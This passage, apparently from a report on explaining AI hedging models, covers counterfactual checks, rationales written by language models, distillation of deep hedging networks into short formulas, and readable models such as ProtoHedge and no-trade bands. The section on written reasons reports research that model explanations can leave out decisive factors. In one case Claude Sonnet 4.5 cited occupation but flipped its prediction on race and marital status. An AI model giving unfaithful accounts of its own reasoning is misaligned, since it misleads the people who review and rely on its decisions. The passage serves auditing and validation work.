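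Or suppose the search finds that the model would have sold 0.516 units if the index price had been 100 instead of the 99.07 it received. With volatility at 20%, the index moves by about 1.3 points on a typical day. A delayed price could therefore explain the 0.93-point difference, and the risk manager would have good reason to check the data feed. Counterfactuals are less helpful for detecting a bet on a rising market, because the drift comes from the training data, not today's inputs.

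The main attraction of a counterfactual is that anyone can check it by entering the altered inputs, running the same version of the model and seeing whether the hedge changes as claimed. This doesn't require a reference set. But many different input changes would usually produce the target hedge, and the closest one may be unrealistic, such as a 10% fall in the index with no change in volatility. Restricting the search to market states that occur in historical data or in the simulator avoids this problem, but may also exclude the unprecedented conditions that a risk manager worries about most.

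### Written reasons from language models

A deep hedging network outputs only numbers, while a language model that trades can also write a paragraph explaining its choice. The paragraph is much easier to read than a list of Shapley values, but it may not give the real cause of the trade.

*LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested language models that managed portfolios. Performance suffered when the researchers delayed the trades, so the decisions depended on current market information. The researchers also used another language model to label each written rationale by whether it mentioned the current position, past prices or news. But these labels show only what the rationales mentioned, and a model can mention the news every day while trading entirely on past prices.

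*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Barez and colleagues suggesting that the plans and reasons language models write may not determine what they do, and may instead be plausible justifications after the fact. Judging by its title, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more optimistic and holds that a model's explanations of itself help people predict its behaviour. The two views are compatible, since an explanation can be a useful guide in most cases and still leave out the decisive factor in some.

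Even the optimistic paper reports a misleading explanation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person would earn more than $50,000 a year and gave occupation as the main reason, without mentioning race or marital status. When the researchers changed the person from white to Black and from never married to divorced, but kept the occupation the same, the model reversed its prediction, which someone relying on its explanation would not have expected.

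A reviewer can check a hedge in the same way. If a language model writes that it reduced the hedge because volatility had fallen, she can restore the old volatility and see whether the hedge goes back up. She should also change inputs that the rationale does not mention, since only those tests can reveal a cause it left out. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so she has to repeat each test several times before concluding that the changed input caused a change in the hedge.

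*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) reports gains from such checks in a system that sorts alerts about possible money laundering. The researchers added counterfactual checks to a version that only retrieved evidence. The flip rate, which reflects how often the system could name a change that would reverse its decision, rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Another measure, which tests whether the rationale changes appropriately when a critical piece of evidence is removed, rose from 0.57 to 0.76. These gains are substantial, but many explanations still fail the test, and none of these studies examined hedging.

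A bank could also have a language model describe the trades of a separate hedging network, but the language model would have no more information about why the network chose 0.470 than a person who saw the same data. With only the market inputs, it can do little more than produce a plausible guess. If the bank gives it SHAP values or counterfactuals, the description can be at most as reliable as they are, and the risk manager should be able to see those numbers.

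## Can a trained hedging model be rewritten as a short formula?

Attributions and counterfactuals explain one hedge at a time, and a busy desk makes too many hedges for anyone to study each one. A reviewer might prefer a short formula that gives nearly the same hedge as the network in every situation, because she could read it once and work out what the model will do before it trades. Distillation means fitting a simpler model to imitate a trained one, and researchers call it policy distillation when the trained model chooses actions.

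Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, first compared networks that hedge S&P 500 options with the Black-Scholes hedge. A reviewer can learn a good deal from that comparison alone. He then distilled the networks into formulas and backtested the formulas on data from later years.

### How the networks learned to hedge

As in the running example, the bank owns one call and sells units of the index against it. Each day the network receives the forward price divided by the strike (forward moneyness), the time to expiry, the existing hedge and the implied volatility. Delta is not an input, so any resemblance between the network's hedge and the Black-Scholes hedge comes from training. The benchmark is the Black-Scholes hedge, recalculated each day from that day's implied volatility.

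Zernikov used historical prices instead of a simulator, closely following a design that Oskari Mikkilä and Juho Kanniainen published in 2023. Each episode follows one call for 21 trading days. To test on 2020, for example, he trained the network on data up to 2018, used 2019 to choose between versions, and then ran the chosen version on 2020. He repeated this for every year from 2015 to 2023, a method called walk-forward testing.

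The daily reward was

reward = 0.3 − 20 × max(−X, 0)

where X is the day's profit or loss multiplied by 100. Only losing days reduce the reward. A hedge that loses 1 on Monday and gains 1 on Tuesday leaves the bank where it started, but it scores as badly as one that loses 1 on Monday and nothing afterwards. The training therefore favours hedges that avoid daily losses, even if their final results are widely spread.

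Zernikov set trading costs to zero and valued options at the midpoint between the buying and selling prices. This makes the results too optimistic for a real desk, but it also means trading costs can't explain a smaller hedge.

### A smaller hedge every year

The table compares each year's network with the Black-Scholes hedge on the same options. Unlike ordinary variance, downside variance counts only bad outcomes. The percentages are converted from Zernikov's log ratios. Asterisks mark differences statistically significant at the 5% level.

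| Test year | Average hedge gap | Reward, network minus benchmark | Downside variance | Ordinary variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −0.036 | +1.946* | −55%* | −16% |
| 2016 | −0.035 | +1.302* | −35%* | −3% |
| 2017 | −0.009 | +0.409* | −15%* | +21% |
| 2018 | −0.026 | +0.523 | −37% | +1% |
| 2019 | −0.027 | +1.205* | −43%* | −17% |
| 2020 | −0.052 | −0.498 | −49%* | −1% |
| 2021 | −0.033 | +1.674* | −36%* | +15% |
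| 2022 | −0.045 | −1.905* | −6% | −11% |
| 2023 | −0.019 | +0.095 | −15%* | +69%* |

On average, the networks sold fewer units than the Black-Scholes benchmark in every year. The share of decisions in which they sold fewer ranged from 57% in 2017 to 96% in 2016. The gap was widest for calls with strikes above the forward price and at times of high implied volatility. For some calls with strikes far below the forward price, the networks sold more than the benchmark.

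There were 75 test episodes in 2015 and 759 in 2022, but many of them are different options over the same 21 days, and a year contains only about twelve such periods. Zernikov allowed for this by resampling the periods first and then the options within them. With so few periods, a single unusual month can still change a year's result.

Zernikov attributes the smaller hedge to the rise in implied volatility that usually cushions a call when the index falls. The hedge that minimises the variance of the combined position is

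h = Δ + ν × Cov(dσ, dS) / Var(dS)

where Δ is the Black-Scholes delta, ν (vega) is the change in the option's price for a one-unit change in implied volatility, and dS and dσ are the changes in the index and in implied volatility. When volatility rises as the index falls, the covariance is negative and h is smaller than Δ.

With this formula, a risk manager can turn a hedge gap into a claim about the market. In the running example, a rise of one percentage point in implied volatility adds about 0.162 to the call's value. Selling 0.470 units minimises the variance if implied volatility rises by about 0.285 percentage points for each one-point fall in the index. With each such fall, the call loses 0.516 through its delta and regains 0.046 through volatility. The risk manager can check the 0.285 figure against recent prices without inspecting the network.

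The idea is older than deep hedging. In *Optimal delta hedging for options* (2017), Hull and White estimated a minimum-variance delta from data on S&P 500 options. *Bartlett's Delta revisited* (2022) wrote the variance-minimising hedge in terms of delta and vega for more complex volatility models. But *Optimal hedging under fast-varying stochastic volatility* (2018) proved that when volatility changes fast enough, the plain Black-Scholes hedge, without the correction, has the lowest variance of hedging costs in the class of hedges it studied.

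Zernikov's results leave open whether the networks also took positions that profit from a rising index. In the test, the networks' average profit beat the benchmark's in every year except 2022, when the index fell by 19.9%. An auditor could retrain a network on price paths with the average rise removed and see how much of the profit gap remains.

Whatever its cause, the smaller hedge changes the market conditions in which the bank loses money. The largest share of the benchmark's daily losses (42.1%) came on days when the index and the call rose and implied volatility fell. For the networks, the largest share (40.9%) came on days when all three fell. A risk manager may dislike this change even if the totals improve, because other parts of the bank are more likely to be losing money when the market falls.

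### When the smaller hedge failed

When the index falls, volatility usually rises, which offsets part of a call's loss. In 2022 volatility hardly rose when the index fell. The network had cut the average hedge by about 9%, from 0.486 to 0.441 units, which is roughly right if changes in volatility offset 9% of the call's loss from the falling index. On days when the index fell that year, they offset less than 3% on average.

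The index and the call also fell together often, in 54.7% of the intervals between hedges, the highest share of any test year. On those days the network's short position recovered 92% of the average loss on the call, while the Black-Scholes hedge recovered about 101%. Those days lowered the network's reward by 5.47 units per episode relative to Black-Scholes, and other days raised it by 3.56. An unlucky training run doesn't explain the shortfall, because Zernikov trained two more networks from different random starting points and both also earned significantly less reward than Black-Scholes in 2022.

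The problem showed up in the daily losses. A bank that looked only at results after 21 days could have missed it, because neither variance nor CVaR was significantly worse in 2022.

In 2023 the network's ordinary variance was 69% higher than the benchmark's, while its downside variance was 15% lower. Movements in the index alone explained 85.8% of the changes in option prices that year, and volatility was only weakly related to the index. The Black-Scholes hedge therefore offset the calls almost perfectly. The network kept its usual smaller hedge, which left the bank with some exposure to the index and produced a few unusually large gains. Ordinary variance includes gains as well as losses, so these gains raised it.

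The 69% is also measured against a very small variance. The unhedged options had a variance of 5.713, which the Black-Scholes hedge reduced to 0.049 and the network reduced to about 0.083. A bank that cares only about losses had little reason to object to the network's results in 2023. The 2022 result is much more serious because the network failed at the task it was trained for.

### From network to formula

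To distil a network, Zernikov froze its weights and fed it many combinations of forward moneyness, time to expiry and implied volatility. For each combination, he subtracted the Black-Scholes hedge from the network's hedge. He then looked for a short formula that reproduces these differences.

He used symbolic regression, which *Teaching the Teacher* (2025), another study of distillation, describes as a search through mathematical expressions for the one that best fits the data. The search usually relies on genetic programming, which starts with random expressions built from the inputs, constants and operations such as addition and multiplication. It measures how well each one fits the data and drops most of the poor ones. It then makes new expressions by swapping parts between the good ones, or by changing a constant or an operation, and measures again. After many rounds, it returns the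 best expressions it has found at different lengths.

Someone still has to choose among them. Zernikov compared the candidates with the network on the year before the test year. He kept those whose average error was within 10% of the smallest and took the shortest. For 2015 this reduced the length from 24 to 6, counting each input, constant and operation as one. The formula for 2016 also has a length of 6, apart from the Black-Scholes delta to which it is added:

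hedge = Δ + σ(eᵐ − 2.949), kept between 0 and 1

Here m is the forward moneyness and σ the implied volatility. In the running example the forward price equals the strike, so m is 1, and the formula gives

0.516 + 0.20 × (2.718 − 2.949) = 0.470

A risk manager can reproduce this hedge on a pocket calculator and see what would change it. The correction is zero when the forward price is about 8% above the strike, negative below that point and positive above it. If implied volatility doubled to 40%, the correction would double to −0.092.

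She can also find places where the formula looks dangerous. With the forward price 10% below the strike and everything else unchanged, the Black-Scholes hedge is 0.104 units and the formula gives 0.006. The formula for 2017, which adds m − 1.045 to the delta, gives zero. A validator could run these cases through the network to see whether it also leaves such calls unhedged or whether the formula fails to match it.

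The correction doesn't depend on the time to expiry either. In the minimum-variance formula, it shrinks as expiry approaches because vega shrinks. The 2016 formula still subtracts 0.046 one day before expiry, when only a jump in volatility of more than two percentage points per index point would justify it. A validator who knows the theory might therefore forbid the formula in the last days before expiry. Zernikov links the formulas to the minimum-variance hedge, which corrects in the same direction, but he adds that they imitate a network trained to avoid losses.

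### A close copy is still a different policy

On the test years, the formulas' hedges differed from the networks' by 0.021 on average, and the correlation between the two was 0.995. Both figures overstate how well the formulas copy the networks. The formulas contain the Black-Scholes delta, which accounts for most of the variation in any sensible hedge, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed. The networks' average gap from Black-Scholes was −0.031, so the copying error is about two thirds the size of the correction that the formulas are supposed to explain. This comparison is rough because positive and negative gaps partly cancel in the networks' average. In 2016, the formulas' hedges differed from the networks' by more than 0.045 in one decision in twenty, which is nearly the whole gap in the running example. A validator should therefore check how well a formula reproduces the hedge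 gap, as well as the hedge.

The formulas did better on average than the networks they imitated when traded on the test years. The table shows the performance of both relative to the Black-Scholes hedge, with the number of years in which each did significantly better or worse than that hedge in brackets.

| Average over nine years | Network | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | +0.528 (5 better, 1 worse) | +1.131 (6 better, 1 worse) |
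| CVaR, worst 5% (higher is better) | +0.101 (1 better) | +0.123 (6 better) |
| Downside variance | −34% (7 better) | −40% (8 better) |
| Ordinary variance | +4% (1 worse) | +1% (1 worse) |

A short formula can outperform the network it copies because a network trained on limited data also learns some noise, which the formula is too simple to reproduce. Zernikov tested this by smoothing the networks' corrections before fitting any formula. The smoothing changed the hedges by only 0.006 on average, yet the reward advantage rose from 0.528 to 0.666. So part of the formulas' improvement probably comes from discarding noise.

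Like the networks, the formulas did worse than Black-Scholes on reward in 2022 and on ordinary variance in 2023. The 2022 formula was the closest copy of any year, with an average error of 0.012, but it earned significantly less reward than the network, by 0.479 units. The 2017 formula was the least accurate copy, yet it earned more reward than the network. Zernikov tried to fix the 2022 formula by using separate expressions for three ranges of moneyness. This reduced the average error to 0.011, but the new version still earned 2.156 units less reward than Black-Scholes, compared with 2.384 units less for the single formula.

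Studies of other tasks also find that how closely a copy matches the original model is a poor guide to how well it performs. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), one simple copy of a game-playing network chose the same action as the original 82.9% of the time but played badly, while another matched its original only 54.7% of the time and outplayed it. Some errors do little harm, while others fall on the few days that decide the result. *Simulation-Based Neural Policies for Portfolio Choice* (2026) found that the share of money in risky assets could be off by several percentage points with little loss of welfare.

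Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, therefore made the simple policy match the trained one most closely where the choice of action makes a large difference to the expected reward. They applied this method to a model that bought or sold a single unit of an asset using data from an order book, the list of offers to buy and sell at each price. Although a standard measure had rated most of the model's inputs as important, the simple policy amounted to one rule, which was to buy when the best bid is for a larger quantity than the best offer and sell when it is for a smaller one.

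Dispoto and colleagues note that the rule is profitable only if trading is free. This makes the distillation more useful to a risk manager, who can see at once that the strategy would probably be unprofitable after real trading costs. That was not apparent from the original model, with its many inputs. A hedging desk could borrow the method by giving more weight to days like those of 2022, though Dispoto and colleagues tested it only on models that choose from a fixed list of actions, whereas a hedge ratio can take any value.

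Copies can also fail when they run on their own. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) copied a network that balances a pole on a cart into a decision tree. The tree's actions correlated strongly with the network's on the same inputs, but when the tree controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between pushing left and right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that a copy's small errors can grow exponentially over time, because each error changes the situation the copy faces next. Hedging is safer in this respect when a bank is too small to move the market, because its trades don't affect later prices. But a hedge that switched back and forth as the tree did would run up large trading costs.

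### Should a firm trade the formula?

A firm that has distilled a network into a formula can hedge with the network and use the formula to explain it, or hedge with the formula itself. In the first case, the formula describes a slightly different policy from the one being traded, and the reviewer doesn't know on which days the difference matters. Hedging with the formula lets her calculate every hedge exactly, so the executed hedge differs from her calculation only if someone or something changed the order. Zernikov's results give no reason to expect the formula to hedge worse on average. For a firm that values auditability, hedging with the formula is the better choice, provided that the firm validates it as a new model and doesn't carry over the network's approval.

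A validator should also ask whether the network was needed. Zernikov compared his hedges with a classical correction in the style of Hull and White, which has only three coefficients, estimated from the previous year's data. Over the nine years, the classical correction earned 0.144 units less reward than the networks and 0.747 less than the formulas, and its downside variance was higher than that of either. Most of this difference comes from 2015, the year with the fewest test episodes, when the classical correction did very badly. Without that year, according to Zernikov's figures, its reward is 0.61 units above the networks' and level with the formulas', but its downside variance is still about 11% higher than the networks' and 19% higher than the formulas'.

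The learned formulas therefore have a real but modest advantage in limiting losses, and a bank might reasonably prefer the classical correction because it has an economic derivation. A simpler rule, which multiplies the Black-Scholes delta by a constant chosen on the previous year's data, did not reduce downside variance on average, so it matters that the correction varies with market conditions. The classical correction also scored significantly lower than Black-Scholes on reward in 2022, because it relied on a relationship between volatility and the index that had weakened. Any hedge that relies on this relationship, learned or not, needs someone to monitor whether it still holds.

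Trading costs are the largest gap in the case for the formula. The networks received the existing hedge as an input, but Zernikov left it out of the formulas. This should matter little without costs, but on a real desk such a formula would adjust the position every day, even when the trade costs more than it is worth. A firm could add a no-trade threshold, though it would then need to test the combination. Or it could skip the network and search directly for a formula that accounts for trading costs. Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé (2013) did this in *Hedging without sweat*, using genetic programming to derive explicit, near-optimal hedging rules.

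The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one author and covers one index, calls that the bank owns and episodes of about a month. Reversing the formula's signs may not work for a bank that has sold calls, the more common case in research on deep hedging, because a reward that penalises only losses affects bought and sold calls differently. Zernikov has published his code, so others can run these tests.

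A hedging desk has little reason to prefer the closest-fitting formula to a shorter one. In Zernikov's tests, the closest-fitting formulas were over 70% longer on average and earned the same reward. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) consistently got better results from the closest-fitting expression than from a compromise between fit and simplicity, but it distilled learning algorithms rather than hedges.

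A firm that repeats the procedure every year will get a different formula each time. For the running example, the 2016 formula gives 0.470 and the 2017 formula gives 0.471. At an implied volatility of 40%, they give 0.440 and 0.487, because only the 2016 formula depends on volatility other than through the delta. Two formulas that give similar results in calm markets can differ in a crisis, so a validator has to check each new formula under stress before it replaces the old one.

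Keeping an old policy for longer may be acceptable if the aim is to limit losses. Zernikov froze each network and ran it on every year from its test year to 2023, which gave 45 combinations of network and year. Downside variance was lower than the benchmark's in 36 of them and never significantly higher, but ordinary variance was significantly higher in 17. He ran this test on the networks, so a firm that wants to keep a formula for several years would have to repeat the test on the formula.

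## Can a hedging model be built so that people can read it?

A formula distilled from a network only approximates it, so someone has to check how far the two differ. Developers can avoid this problem by training a model whose own calculations a person can follow. In hedging, researchers have tried models that use stored examples of market conditions, decision trees, and networks that output a range of acceptable hedges instead of a single number.

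### Comparing today's market with stored examples

*ProtoHedge* (Faloughi, Guo and Luk, 2025) replaces the neural network in deep hedging with a list of market states, called prototypes, and a trade for each one. A program chooses the prototypes by grouping similar states in the training data and keeping the most central state from each group. Training then adjusts the trades to minimise the chosen measure of risk, while the prototypes stay fixed.

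To hedge, the model calculates the squared distance d between today's market state and each prototype. It gives prototype k the weight

wₖ = exp(−dₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

and trades the weighted average of all the prototypes' trades. A cap keeps each prototype's trade within five units either way. Suppose there are only three prototypes.

| Prototype | Squared distance | exp(−d) | Weight | Learned trade |
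|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.684 | buy 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.368 | 0.278 | buy 0.3 |
| C | 3 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0 |

The model buys 0.684 × 0.5 + 0.278 × 0.3 + 0.038 × 0 = 0.43 units. Prototype A contributes 0.34 units, so a reviewer who thinks the trade is too large would start with it. She can check whether A resembles today's market and whether buying 0.5 units would be sensible in that state. She also needs to know what the bank already held, because the output is the change in the position, not the whole hedge.

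Faloughi and colleagues tested the model on the case of a bank that has sold a call option and can adjust its hedge on 20 dates, about a week apart, with small trading costs. They trained the model to minimize CVaR, here the average loss in the worst half of cases.

| Simulated market | Prototypes | Inputs | Result against the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant volatility | 100 | Index price, existing hedge, time left | 0.40% worse |
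| Changing volatility and drift | 500 | The same, plus the price of a traded option and the holding in it | 0.33% worse |

These losses are small, but the paper's figures don't support its conclusion that the model also replicates the optimal analytical hedge in the market with constant volatility. On the training measure, ProtoHedge was 13.1% worse than the Black-Scholes hedge. The same figures imply that the neural network was about 12.7% worse, so readability explains little of the gap. But matching the network is a weak test, because the network itself did worse than a textbook formula in the market for which the formula was designed.

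The explanations also need more care than the paper suggests. Faloughi and colleagues say that similarity to a "2008-style financial crisis" could serve as the model's explanation for a large defensive trade, but that label is only an illustration. Their prototypes came from simulators without price jumps, and each consists of three or five numbers. The researchers leave to future work whether prototypes drawn from real data would match recognisable crises.

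The model also passes the market data through an encoder before calculating the distances. The encoder is a single network layer that rescales and mixes the inputs and sets negative results to zero, so two different market states can have a distance of zero between them. Elsewhere the paper describes a simpler version, which standardises the inputs and calculates a weighted distance. A validator would have to read the code to see which version produced the results.

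Researchers who build prototype models for images already know this problem. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that crafted noise or JPEG compression artifacts could mislead such a model's explanations, because similarity inside the model differs from similarity in the picture. *This looks like what?* (2025) reproduces a case in which a bird-identification model gave similarity scores above 0.95 to examples that may look quite different to a person. ProtoHedge's encoder has only one layer, which limits the risk, but a reviewer should still see each prototype's original market values next to today's, as the ProtoHedge paper's charts show for the five nearest prototypes. The reviewer would also need the combined weight of those five, because if it is only 40%, the other 95 prototypes account for most of the explanation.

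Another problem is that the weights always sum to one, so they don't show whether today's market is close to anything in the list. If the squared distances in the example were 10.1, 11 and 13, today's market would be far from everything in the list, but the weights would be the same and the model would still buy 0.43 units. A reviewer who sees only the weights can't tell a familiar market from an unprecedented one, so the firm should show her the distances too.

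A prototype's trade also doesn't have to make sense on its own, because the training objective depends only on the weighted averages. Two nearly identical prototypes with trades of 1.3 and −0.3 produce the same average as two with trades of 0.5. Still, the trades mostly look sensible in the paper's chart of all 500 prototypes. The model tends to buy in states where the sold call is likely to pay out and sell where it isn't, and it trades more decisively near expiry, as theory predicts. But no trader or risk manager has tested whether the explanations help, which Faloughi and colleagues name as a next step.

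### Following a decision through trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the index price is above 1.02. The answers lead to a "leaf", which holds the tree's output, a number. One small tree gives a crude hedge, so Aaslund and colleagues used boosting in X Hedging. Boosting adds trees one after another, each fitted to reduce the errors that remain, and the hedge is the weighted sum of their outputs. Every trading date has its own set of trees.

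Backpropagation, the backwards calculation that trains a deep hedging network on all dates together, doesn't work with ordinary trees, because a small change to a threshold either sends a case to another leaf or has no effect. Aaslund and colleagues therefore train one date at a time, holding the hedges on all other dates fixed. The program calculates the final profit or loss on every simulated path and how the loss would change with a slightly larger hedge on that date. It then adds trees that move the hedges in the direction that reduces the loss. It starts with the last date and works back to the first, then goes through all the dates 15 more times in random order, allowing more and larger trees each time.

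This method restricts the choice of risk measure. The software, LightGBM, needs the second derivative of the loss as well as the first, and for CVaR the second derivative is zero almost everywhere. So Aaslund and colleagues instead minimised the average squared result in the worst half of cases. A bank that has defined its risk limits in CVaR would be training the model on a different measure.

They also go too far in saying that tree-based models cannot be trained by backpropagation. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a way to train a single decision tree as a policy using gradients, and *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) optimises a complete tree directly. A single tree would be much easier to read than a boosted set, though it would still need to hedge well enough.

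Aaslund and colleagues show how a person can trace a decision by following one tree on the eighth of ten dates, with the index at 1.03. Each step compares the price with a threshold, and the path ends at a leaf with the value 0.06. The tree's leaves contain between 21 and 1,952 simulated cases, and a leaf with few cases is less reliable.

The paper presents 0.06 as the predicted hedge, but if the option is a call like the one in the main tests, the Black-Scholes hedge at that point would be between 0.8 and 0.9. The 0.06 is therefore probably the output of one tree, which the model adds to the outputs of many others. The settings for the last round of training allow up to 85 trees per date, with up to 25 leaves each, or up to about 2,500 trees for a 30-day option. Aaslund and colleagues acknowledge that a set of trees is less transparent than one tree, but cite a user study in which people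 understood the two almost equally well.

In the tests, a reviewer can read the whole policy without tracing the trees. The index price is the only input, so she can plot the hedge against the price for each date, which gives about 30 curves. She could do the same with the neural network, which has the same single input, so the tests don't show that trees are easier to audit. The published curves for X Hedging are smoother than the real policy, because a tree's hedge changes in steps and the researchers smoothed them for the charts. On a trading desk, a small price move across one of those steps would trigger a trade.

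Leaving out volatility does no harm in these simulations because it is constant, but a real trading desk would need it. The existing position is also left out, even though the best trade depends on it when there are trading costs.

### How well the trees hedged

The main tests simulate a bank that has sold a 30-day option with a strike equal to the current index price of 1. The bank adjusts its hedge daily and pays 0.1% of the value traded. The benchmark is the Black-Scholes hedge with a cost adjustment that Hayne Leland proposed in 1985. This adjustment raises the volatility in the formula from 30% to about 30.8%. Aaslund and colleagues trained the models on 200,000 paths and tested them on 100,000 others.

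| Hedge | Call: standard deviation of result | Call: computing time | Put: standard deviation of result | Put: computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-adjusted Black-Scholes | 0.00565 | 10 minutes | 0.00423 | 15 minutes |
| Neural network | 0.00589 | 11.8 hours | 0.00607 | 12.7 hours |
| X Hedging | 0.00585 | 10.8 hours | 0.00460 | 9.0 hours |

The formula had the lowest standard deviation in both tests and in the paper's six others. In six of the eight tests, including these two, the models were trained to limit bad outcomes, not to minimise the standard deviation, and the paper's tables don't give the measure they were trained on. In the other two tests, which used squared error, X Hedging's standard deviation was still about 2% higher than the formula's.

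The results for puts seem to contain a labelling error. With zero interest rates, a put and a call with the same strike need hedges exactly one unit apart, so their results should vary by nearly the same amount. The Black-Scholes figures fit this only if one swaps the put in the table with a put that has a strike of 1.1. The formula ranks first with or without this swap.

X Hedging took 25% less time than the neural network in total across the eight tests, based on the paper's reported times, not the roughly 30% stated in its text. It was slower in two of the tests.

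X Hedging also seems to need less data. When Aaslund and colleagues cut the training set to 20,000 paths, the network's hedges for a put often strayed far from the benchmark, especially at prices well away from the strike, while X Hedging's stayed close. They show this only as curves for three dates and don't report the resulting losses. If the finding holds more widely, it may explain why the network in the *ProtoHedge* tests, which had 10,000 training paths, did so badly against Black-Scholes.

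Another test of X Hedging used a market with sudden jumps and no trading costs, and did not include a neural network for comparison. A jump occurs on about 4% of the 30-day paths. The benchmark was the delta from a pricing formula that allows for jumps. In the worst 1% of cases, X Hedging lost 0.139 on average and the benchmark lost 0.157. But X Hedging did worse in less extreme cases. Its loss exceeded 0.036 in one case out of 40, compared with 0.021 for the benchmark. The standard deviation of its results was also about 4% higher. Both hedges lost around 0.7 on their worst path because nobody can adjust a position during a jump, so a bank that wants protection from jumps has to buy options, whichever model it uses.

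### A range in which the bank does not trade

When trading costs money, a bank shouldn't correct every small departure from the ideal hedge, because the market may move back and make the trade unnecessary. *No-Transaction Band Network* (Imaki, Imajo and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network built on this idea, which outputs a lower and an upper bound for the hedge. The bank trades only if its existing hedge lies outside these bounds, and then just enough to reach the nearest one.

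For small costs, a formula that Whalley and Wilmott published in 1997 gives the approximate distance from the Black-Scholes hedge to each bound:

half-width = (3cSΓ² / 2λ)^(1/3)

Here c is the trading cost as a share of the value traded, S is the index price, and λ sets how strongly the entropic risk measure penalises losses. Γ (gamma) is the change in delta for a one-unit change in the index, about 0.049 in the running example. With λ = 1 and c = 0.027%, the half-width is 0.046, so the band runs from 0.470 to 0.562 units sold.

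A bank with no hedge would therefore sell 0.470 units, the number that puzzled the risk manager. A bank already short 0.50 would leave its position alone, and one short 0.60 would buy back 0.038. She can use the band and the desk's actual costs to check whether the model is saving on trading costs. If costs were eight times as high, the band would be twice as wide.

The band also makes training easier, because the network doesn't need the existing position as an input. An ordinary deep hedging network does, so it has to learn a different response for every position the bank might hold. In simulations with constant volatility, the band network reached its best result in fewer than 100 rounds of training, while an ordinary network had not reached its best after 1,000. Imaki and colleagues also proved that a band is the best strategy for a wide class of options and attitudes to risk, provided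 costs are proportional to the value traded and the payoff is smooth enough.

The no-trade threshold that François and colleagues trained is a simpler version of the idea. They found that it helped more as trading costs rose and also improved a conventional delta-gamma hedge. Some of the benefit of a learned hedge under trading costs may therefore come from trading less often, which a bank can do without a neural network.

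A reviewer of a band network can see why the bank traded, but not why the network put the bounds where it did. *Bridging Stochastic Control and Deep Hedging* (Arzel and Lehdili, 2026) makes the bounds easier to explain by starting from the Whalley-Wilmott band and training the network to output only corrections to it. A reviewer can then question the corrections, much as she would question a hedge gap. In the paper's simulations, this version traded less often than an ordinary network at every cost level tested, and had a better CVaR. It relies on Black-Scholes values, so the paper recommends a version without the preset width where the formula's assumptions don't fit.

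They also replaced the hard bounds with a smooth function, to help training:

new hedge = m + h × tanh(10 × (old hedge − m) / h)

where m is the middle of the band and h its half-width. They describe this as a close approximation to the hard bounds, but as printed it isn't one. In the running example, a bank short 0.525 is inside the band and shouldn't trade, yet the formula gives 0.560. The function pushes almost any position towards one of the bounds. The error may be only in the paper, but a validator would have to run the code to find out. A design that sounds simple still needs testing, though it helps that one line of arithmetic exposes the fault.

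### When is a readable model worth choosing?

The best argument for a readable model is that its calculation itself explains the hedge. With an opaque network, a reviewer has to rely on attributions, which can mislead. Familiar inputs alone don't make a model readable. Lucius and colleagues suggest that risk managers can inspect which signals drove a hedge, but their analysis doesn't explain any individual trades.

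However, a reviewer who can follow the calculation can't be sure that the hedge is right. ProtoHedge would treat a stale index price like any other and match it to the nearest prototypes. It could also learn to bet on a rising market. A reviewer is more likely to notice that bet in ProtoHedge than in a neural network because she can list all the trades, but each trade might still look plausible.

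The evidence that readable models hedge almost as well as less readable ones is limited. Most of it comes from simulated markets with constant volatility, where the Black-Scholes hedge is already hard to beat, so a flexible model has little chance to show an advantage. *Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions* (2026) argues that much of the deep hedging literature favours the learned policy by using simulated prices and benchmarks that ignore most trading costs. The criticism about costs is sound, and Aaslund and colleagues address it by using Leland's adjustment. The criticism about simulated prices is less convincing when the simulator follows the benchmark's own assumptions, which should help the benchmark. Still, ProtoHedge and X Hedging have not been tested on real prices in published work, whereas Zernikov's distilled formulas have.

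*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 sets of tabular data. Symbolic regression, which Zernikov used, and explainable boosting machines were the best at predicting numbers. Explainable boosting machines add up a separate curve for each input, so a reviewer can look at the curves one at a time. Models designed to be as compact as possible took significantly longer to train. The comparison wasn't about hedging, but a hedge ratio is a number that depends on a few inputs, so both methods are natural candidates.

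The case for readable models weakens as the book grows. For a desk that trades 300 instruments, ProtoHedge with 500 prototypes would need 150,000 learned trades, too many for anyone to read. The distances would also become less informative. With 300 independent inputs on a standard scale, squared distances average about 600 and typically differ from one another by tens of units. Since the weights depend on exp(−d), the nearest prototype would usually get almost all the weight, and the hedge would jump whenever a different one became the nearest. An encoder could shrink the distances, but the explanation would then depend even more on the encoder. Faloughi and colleagues acknowledge that large portfolios would be a substantial computational challenge. X Hedging would need about 750,000 trees if each of the 300 instruments had its own set.

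Splitting the book into single options, each with its own readable band, can make the hedge too expensive. Arzel and Lehdili simulated a bank that had sold one call and bought another with a higher strike. With trading costs of 1%, the bank needed a price of 0.0964 to compensate it for the risk and cost if it hedged the two calls together, and 0.1056 if it hedged them separately. The risks of the two calls partly cancel, so hedging them separately makes the bank pay for trades it doesn't need. When a bank hedges with several instruments, the decision to trade one also depends on its holdings of the others, and Imaki and colleagues left that case open.

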